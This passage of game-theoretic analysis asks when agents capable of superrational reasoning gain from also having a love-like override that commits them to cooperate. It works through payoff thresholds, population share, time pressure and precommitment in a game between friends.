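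Consider agents that can both reason superrationally and form an attachment like love. Let *s* be the share of their dilemmas in which superrational reasoning is enough for both players to cooperate. The override changes nothing in those cases. In the rest, suppose that an agent with the override meets another agent that has it, and both recognise this, with probability *v*. Both then get 3 instead of 1. With probability *m*, it meets a successful mimic and gets 0 instead of 1. If having the override lowers its payoff by *k* in every dilemma, an agent does better with it when

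(1 − *s*)(2*v* − *m*) > *k*

If *v* is 0.5 and both *m* and *k* are 0.1, the override is worth having unless reasoning is enough in more than 89 per cent of dilemmas. If every payoff is ten times larger and *k* stays the same, the threshold rises to almost 99 per cent. So even a rarely needed override can survive if the stakes are high enough when it is needed, as long as the higher stakes don't also attract better mimics.

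Lack of time makes the override more valuable. Suppose each player finishes reasoning in 40 per cent of dilemmas, independently of the other. Both then finish in 16 per cent. If half of those pairs reason similarly enough to cooperate, *s* is 0.08, and the override can help in the other 92 per cent. Giving the players more time would raise *s*, but it wouldn't make dissimilar players reason alike.

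The value of the override also depends on how many others have it, because an attachment is useless if nobody returns it. Suppose agents with the override recognise each other nine times out of ten, so that *v* is 0.9 times their share of the population, and *m* and *k* are still 0.1. If reasoning is enough in half of all dilemmas, the override spreads once more than a sixth of the population has it. If reasoning is enough in 80 per cent, more than a third must have it at the start. If reasoning is enough in 95 per cent, the override disappears however common it was to begin with.

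A population could therefore lose the override and be unable to get it back. Suppose that for many generations agents have plenty of time and deal mostly with others like themselves. Reasoning is then enough 95 per cent of the time, and the override dies out. If later agents are more hurried or more varied and the figure falls to 50 per cent, the override would be useful again, but the first few agents to have it would meet almost nobody who reciprocated. Half of the population's dilemmas would then end in mutual defection, although ancestors who had the override could have cooperated in many of them.

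Superrational reasoning may also never cover some cases, however much time the agents have. In the game between friends, suppose you have been lucky and your friend hasn't. Helping leaves you with 2 points instead of 3. Even if your friend is an exact replica of you, they have no choice to make, so your helping can't be evidence that they are helping you. An evidential reasoner who cares only about its own payoff would keep all 3 points. Before it knew who would be lucky, it would have wanted both friends to adopt a policy of helping, since that raises each friend's average from 1.5 points to 1.75. An agent that followed the policy it would have chosen in advance would help even without love. An agent that decides again once it knows its luck would need something to hold it to that policy, and love could do this.
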